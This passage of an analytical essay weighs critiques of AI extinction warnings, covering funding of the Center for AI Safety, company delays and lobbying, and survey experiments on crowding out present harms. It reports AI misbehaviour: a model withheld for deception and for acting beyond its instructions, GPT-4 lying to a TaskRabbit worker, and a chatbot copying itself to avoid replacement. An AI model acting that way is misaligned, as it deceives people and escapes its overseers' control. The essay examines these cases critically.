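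Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help across a wide range of possible risks and to reject restrictions on AI development. One of their readers objected that anyone who cannot estimate the risk cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but it concerns who must justify a policy and does not show that the danger is small. Their criticism of probability estimates also applies to the alien comparison, because "exceedingly unlikely" is a probability judgement too.

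### What progress since 2023 changes

The systems of late 2026 are far more capable than the chatbot and image generator that the Fast Company essayist had in mind. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey expected AI to need 27 years to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took about three. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. According to Klainerman, as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it together.

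A month later the company released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts from across mathematics, and Klainerman accepts that many of the results are correct. He points out that famous open problems suit AI well because mathematicians have already formulated the question and developed many of the methods. But he does not think AI has shown that it can invent new concepts and new fields. He also says the Navier–Stokes solution, though technically impressive, teaches little about how real fluids behave.

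In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's strong performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its weaker performance on open-ended ones. AI can solve a problem that resisted generations of mathematicians, but when they tested whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

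These results strengthen the advocates' first premise, that companies may soon build systems more capable than people, but do little to support the others. Soares himself treats whether AIs can get much smarter as a separate question from why they would want strange things, and why and how that would kill people. A mathematical proof is evidence only on the first question. A system could outdo every mathematician and still have no aims beyond its task, no access to anything dangerous and operators who can switch it off. Aaronson wrote in 2023 that the story from a training run to everyone's death had "a few too many gaps", and greater capability fills only some of them.

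Klainerman even doubts that the mathematical results point towards runaway self-improvement, in which each AI designs a better one at an accelerating pace. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an existing program, rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, but people chose the goals and the tests. He compares the state of the art to attempts to create life from chemicals. Chemists have made many of the components but cannot get them to work together as a living cell. This is a good reason not to treat runaway self-improvement as established, but it is a weaker answer to Soares. His argument depends on a system that surpasses people and has the wrong goals, and human engineers could build one step by step without it.

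### A position between the camps

Kapoor and colleagues agree with much of what existential-risk advocates say about AI's capabilities but reject much of what the advocates infer from it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. They had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, that AI resembles electricity or the internet more than a separate species. One of their examples now is medicine, where AI may find promising drugs quickly but clinical trials take years. In their view, people who believe superintelligence will remove such obstacles overlook this, and so do critics of the industry whose main answer is to slow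 AI's progress. They are just as critical of people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They would rather ask how to make drug testing faster without making it less safe.

Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad set of defences against AI risk, of which aligning the models is only one. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. Focusing on resilience avoids much of the disagreement over probabilities, because a hospital or power grid that can survive a cyberattack is worth having whether the chance of extinction is one in a million or one in twenty. It would also protect people from harms AI can already cause.

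How far resilience can replace caution in building the most capable systems depends on what those systems would be like. Clinical trials and slow-moving organisations delay the use of AI that people are trying to adopt. They would do less to stop the machine Soares describes, which pursues its own ends without waiting for approval, although it would still need electricity, equipment and people or robots to act for it. Kapoor and colleagues expect those needs to give society time to respond, while Soares expects a sufficiently capable machine to find a way around them. The Navier–Stokes solution and the rejected research papers cannot settle this disagreement.

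## Do extinction warnings serve the industry and displace present harms?

The size of the risk is still in dispute, but three of the complaints in Giansiracusa's Fast Company essay do not depend on it: that people with a stake in the extinction story engineered it, that AI companies use it as marketing, and that it draws attention away from present harms. Each could be true without the others. A movement might fund a warning that takes no attention from other causes, and a sincere warning might leave legislators little time for present harms.

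### Who paid for the extinction statement

The essayist was right about the Center for AI Safety's funding. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support* (2022) records a grant of $5.16 million in November 2022. Dustin Moskovitz gives away much of his fortune through Open Philanthropy, and his foundation, Good Ventures, lists two more grants from before the extinction statement. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) records $1.43 million in February 2023 for a fellowship for philosophers, a workshop and some prizes. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support* (2023) records $4.03 million in April, the month before the statement. Sam Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, transferred at least $6.5 million to the center in 2022, according to a court motion described in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group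 for Donation Information* (2023). By the time of the motion, FTX was bankrupt and investigating where its assets had gone.

That makes at least $17 million from effective altruist funders in under a year and a half. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy (2023) made a final "exit grant" of $1.87 million, which it expected to provide about a year of operating support. By that standard $17 million is a lot, and it was very probably most of the center's income. But the money was not secret, and Open Philanthropy's public grants database says its grants to the center were meant to reduce risks from AI.

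Money can pay for staff to draft a sentence and collect signatures, but it was not the source of the idea here. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect thinking machines to take control eventually. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that a machine might pursue the purpose its makers had given it rather than the one they really wanted. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of runaway self-improvement to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. None of the three men had an AI product to sell. They made these arguments decades before effective altruism existed, so the movement did not invent the story, though it could still have engineered its spread.

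For their course paper *Why They're Worried*, the MIT students Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec (2023) asked signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. Almost nobody had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market.

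Most interviewees brought up lost jobs. They also worried about propaganda, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, fraud with cloned voices, and a few companies becoming more powerful than most countries. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the low pay and lack of psychological support for content moderators, which is much the same complaint Gebru and her colleagues made against the letter. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few who worried most about extinction. He thought even a 1% chance was reason enough not to build anything more powerful than GPT-4.

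About three quarters of the people contacted did not contribute, and the students acknowledge that their sample was small and biased. They also asked about the pause letter, not the extinction statement. Still, their respondents were clearly not just repeating what effective altruists had written for them. But the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter and approached hundreds of researchers before publishing it, and readers then took the signatures as support for fears that most of these respondents did not share. To that extent, the organisers did shape the story. The extinction statement is less open to this kind of misunderstanding because its signatories had only one sentence to agree with.

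### What a motive can and cannot show

Even if Giansiracusa were right about every motive, how much that should change a reader's mind depends on whether the reader is relying on someone's word or on an argument.

In an invented example, a reader thinks a danger has a 5% chance of being real. An expert would warn of it 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not, so by Bayes' rule the expert's warning raises the reader's estimate to about 32%. If the expert profits from warnings and would give this one 80% of the time even if there were no danger, the estimate rises only to 5.6%. A motive can therefore make testimony almost worthless, but it can't make it evidence against the danger, since the estimate never falls below 5%.

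Readers can check an argument whoever makes it. Who funds Soares's institute has no bearing on whether he is right that engineers mostly cannot read the models they train. But the extinction statement rests on its signatories' names alone, so it is fair to ask what they stood to gain. Academic defences of the warnings can be judged the same way. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. His affiliation is a good reason to check their evidence, though not to ignore it.

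### Are the warnings marketing?

Companies rarely advertise that their products might kill people, and Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of what they sold. AI could be an exception because, unlike a warning that cigarettes kill, a warning that AI might overpower humanity makes the product sound very capable. If the warnings were only marketing, AI companies would issue them freely, go on selling, and resist any rule that forced them to act on the warnings.

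On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Nobody who thought the warnings were mere talk would have predicted that OpenAI would give up sales for these reasons. But a model that deceives its users is also a bad product, so ordinary quality control could explain the decision without any fear of catastrophe. The loss was also short-lived, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195*.

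Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as quality control, because the model did not exist yet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable" but argues that companies must slow down enough to proceed safely. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he says Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut.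 A newly listed company has a reason to look responsible, but also a reason not to tell its new shareholders that the next model will be late.

The delay may do very little for safety. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figure is low because research continues while pretraining is paused. Anthropic's other promise, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones, would do more. If the company kept this promise throughout the period of rapid automation, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

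Lifland's estimate is about how much the delay improves safety, while the marketing claim is about how much it hurts Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be exaggerating, since his researchers were still working, but a delay can hurt a company considerably and still make the world hardly any safer. If this one did, it is evidence that Anthropic believes its warnings but has done little to address the danger.

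Anthropic's lobbying fits the marketing claim much better. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. An extinction risk would easily exceed those thresholds, but it would be harder to show that the risk was imminent. Soares fears a system that behaves well until it is too late to switch off, and a government would struggle to prove that such a system was about to do anything.

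Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls Anthropic's draft AI bill much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act. He thinks it would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, and that it reads as if Anthropic's business interests had won. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would rewrite that part after safety advocates reacted furiously.

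Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft as a translation of the company's existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices, not a full list of what it wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Cimino and replies that circulating a bill means asking for what is in it. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. The company may have been sincere about the danger all along and still have preferred a law that suited it. But someone who suspected the warnings were marketing would have predicted the draft, unlike someone who took them at face value.

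The people most worried about extinction were prominent among the draft's critics, which counts against the view that their warnings serve the industry. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. No AI company could want customers to take that advice. In the November 2026 midterm elections, groups campaigning for AI safety opposed groups backed by the AI industry. The industry would have had little reason to be on the other side if fear of AI were reliably good for business. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the safety groups did well and the industry's did poorly.

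### Experiments retold as horror stories

Companies can also benefit when other people exaggerate for them. Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compares two famous anecdotes with the records of the experiments behind them.

In 2024, Yuval Noah Harari told a story on American television about GPT-4 and a captcha, the distorted puzzle websites use to keep out robots. He said GPT-4 could not solve the puzzle, so it went to the site TaskRabbit, hired a person and claimed to have a vision impairment. One of the hosts called this terrifying. The transcripts show that researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone and had given it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a credit card. They also dealt with the worker on its behalf and prompted it when it lost track of the task. GPT-4 did make up the excuse about its eyesight.

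Geoffrey Hinton told the second story in London in July 2025. In his telling, a chatbot learned that researchers were going to replace it and copied itself to another server, which Hinton took as a sign that it did not want to be shut down. In the transcripts the journalist consulted, researchers had ordered the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost". They then gave it an email explaining that the company no longer shared that aim and was therefore replacing it, along with information on how it might copy itself. Hinton told Quanta that he had relied on a paragraph in a document Anthropic published about Claude 4.

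Both retellings left out the instructions, so a system following orders seemed to have a will of its own. Harari's version closely matched OpenAI's account in GPT-4's system card, a document describing a model's training and faults. That account also left out the prompts and the human help. The journalist suspects that companies publish such stories because fear is free advertising. This is a guess about motive, and two examples cannot show how common the problem is. The mistake is easy to make, though, and Quanta had to correct its own description of how people had intervened in the TaskRabbit test.

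Hinton replied to the journalist that any sufficiently intelligent system will work out that it must survive to achieve the goals people give it, an argument that does not depend on the anecdote. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, answered that a person sent to fetch coffee does not start by gathering all the world's resources. She also said that a system merely playing a role could do catastrophic damage if it had access to someone's bank account. A misleading anecdote is a reason to have less trust in the person who tells it, but it does not help resolve this disagreement.

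### Crowding out public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. All three samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

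Participants saw five headlines with short opening texts about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across subjects. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

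The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, but they did not reliably lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms, by 0.18 points. That rise was smaller in the third experiment and no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses. Only the second experiment produced a result that looks like distraction, with the headlines lowering the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction, this effect just missed the usual threshold for significance, and in the larger third experiment it was slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI more likely to cause present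 harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the crowding-out claim, that people who hear about extinction stop worrying about anything else. But reading five headlines may affect people differently from three years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas editors have limited space on the front page and must choose which dangers to cover. Hoes limited her own claim, telling the University of Zurich's news service that talk of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

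Extinction warnings may not hold the public's attention well enough to draw much of it away from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that the warnings have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. The 2026 midterms fit that pattern. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), lists job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres and children's use of chatbots among the issues on which candidates of both parties campaigned. Candidates did so even after prominent researchers had publicly warned that summer and autumn that AI might kill everyone.

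### Crowding out laws and money

Displacement of present harms is more plausible among governments and funders, which have limited time and money, than in public opinion. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that existential risk was discussed in 2023 at the White House, in Downing Street and in the European Parliament, before Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. Critics, including the editors of *Nature*, thought it was getting too much attention. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that rich countries' preoccupation with future suffering can leave them ignorant of what people elsewhere already suffer, such as misinformation campaigns in Kenya.

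Policymakers still paid attention to present harms. The House of Lords concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They find little support for the claim that extinction warnings crowd out attention to present harms, although they accept that there may be some trade-offs.

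Their examples end in 2024, and attention in Washington may have shifted since. Amodei's outline for federal legislation has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. None of those headings is about copyright, discrimination or wages. If Congress passes only one large AI law, the companies and safety advocates now arguing over its terms could leave these issues out without intending to. This is the most credible form of crowding out, but it has not been shown to happen. The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

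The grants to the Center for AI Safety do not settle whether extinction warnings displace work on present harms either. The grants crowded out that work only if the donors would otherwise have funded it. Open Philanthropy also funds global health, farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness, so without its interest in AI risk it might well have given the money to those causes rather than to research on biased algorithms. People are harder to replace than money, and a philosopher who took up the center's fellowship might otherwise have spent the year on the ethics of systems already in use.
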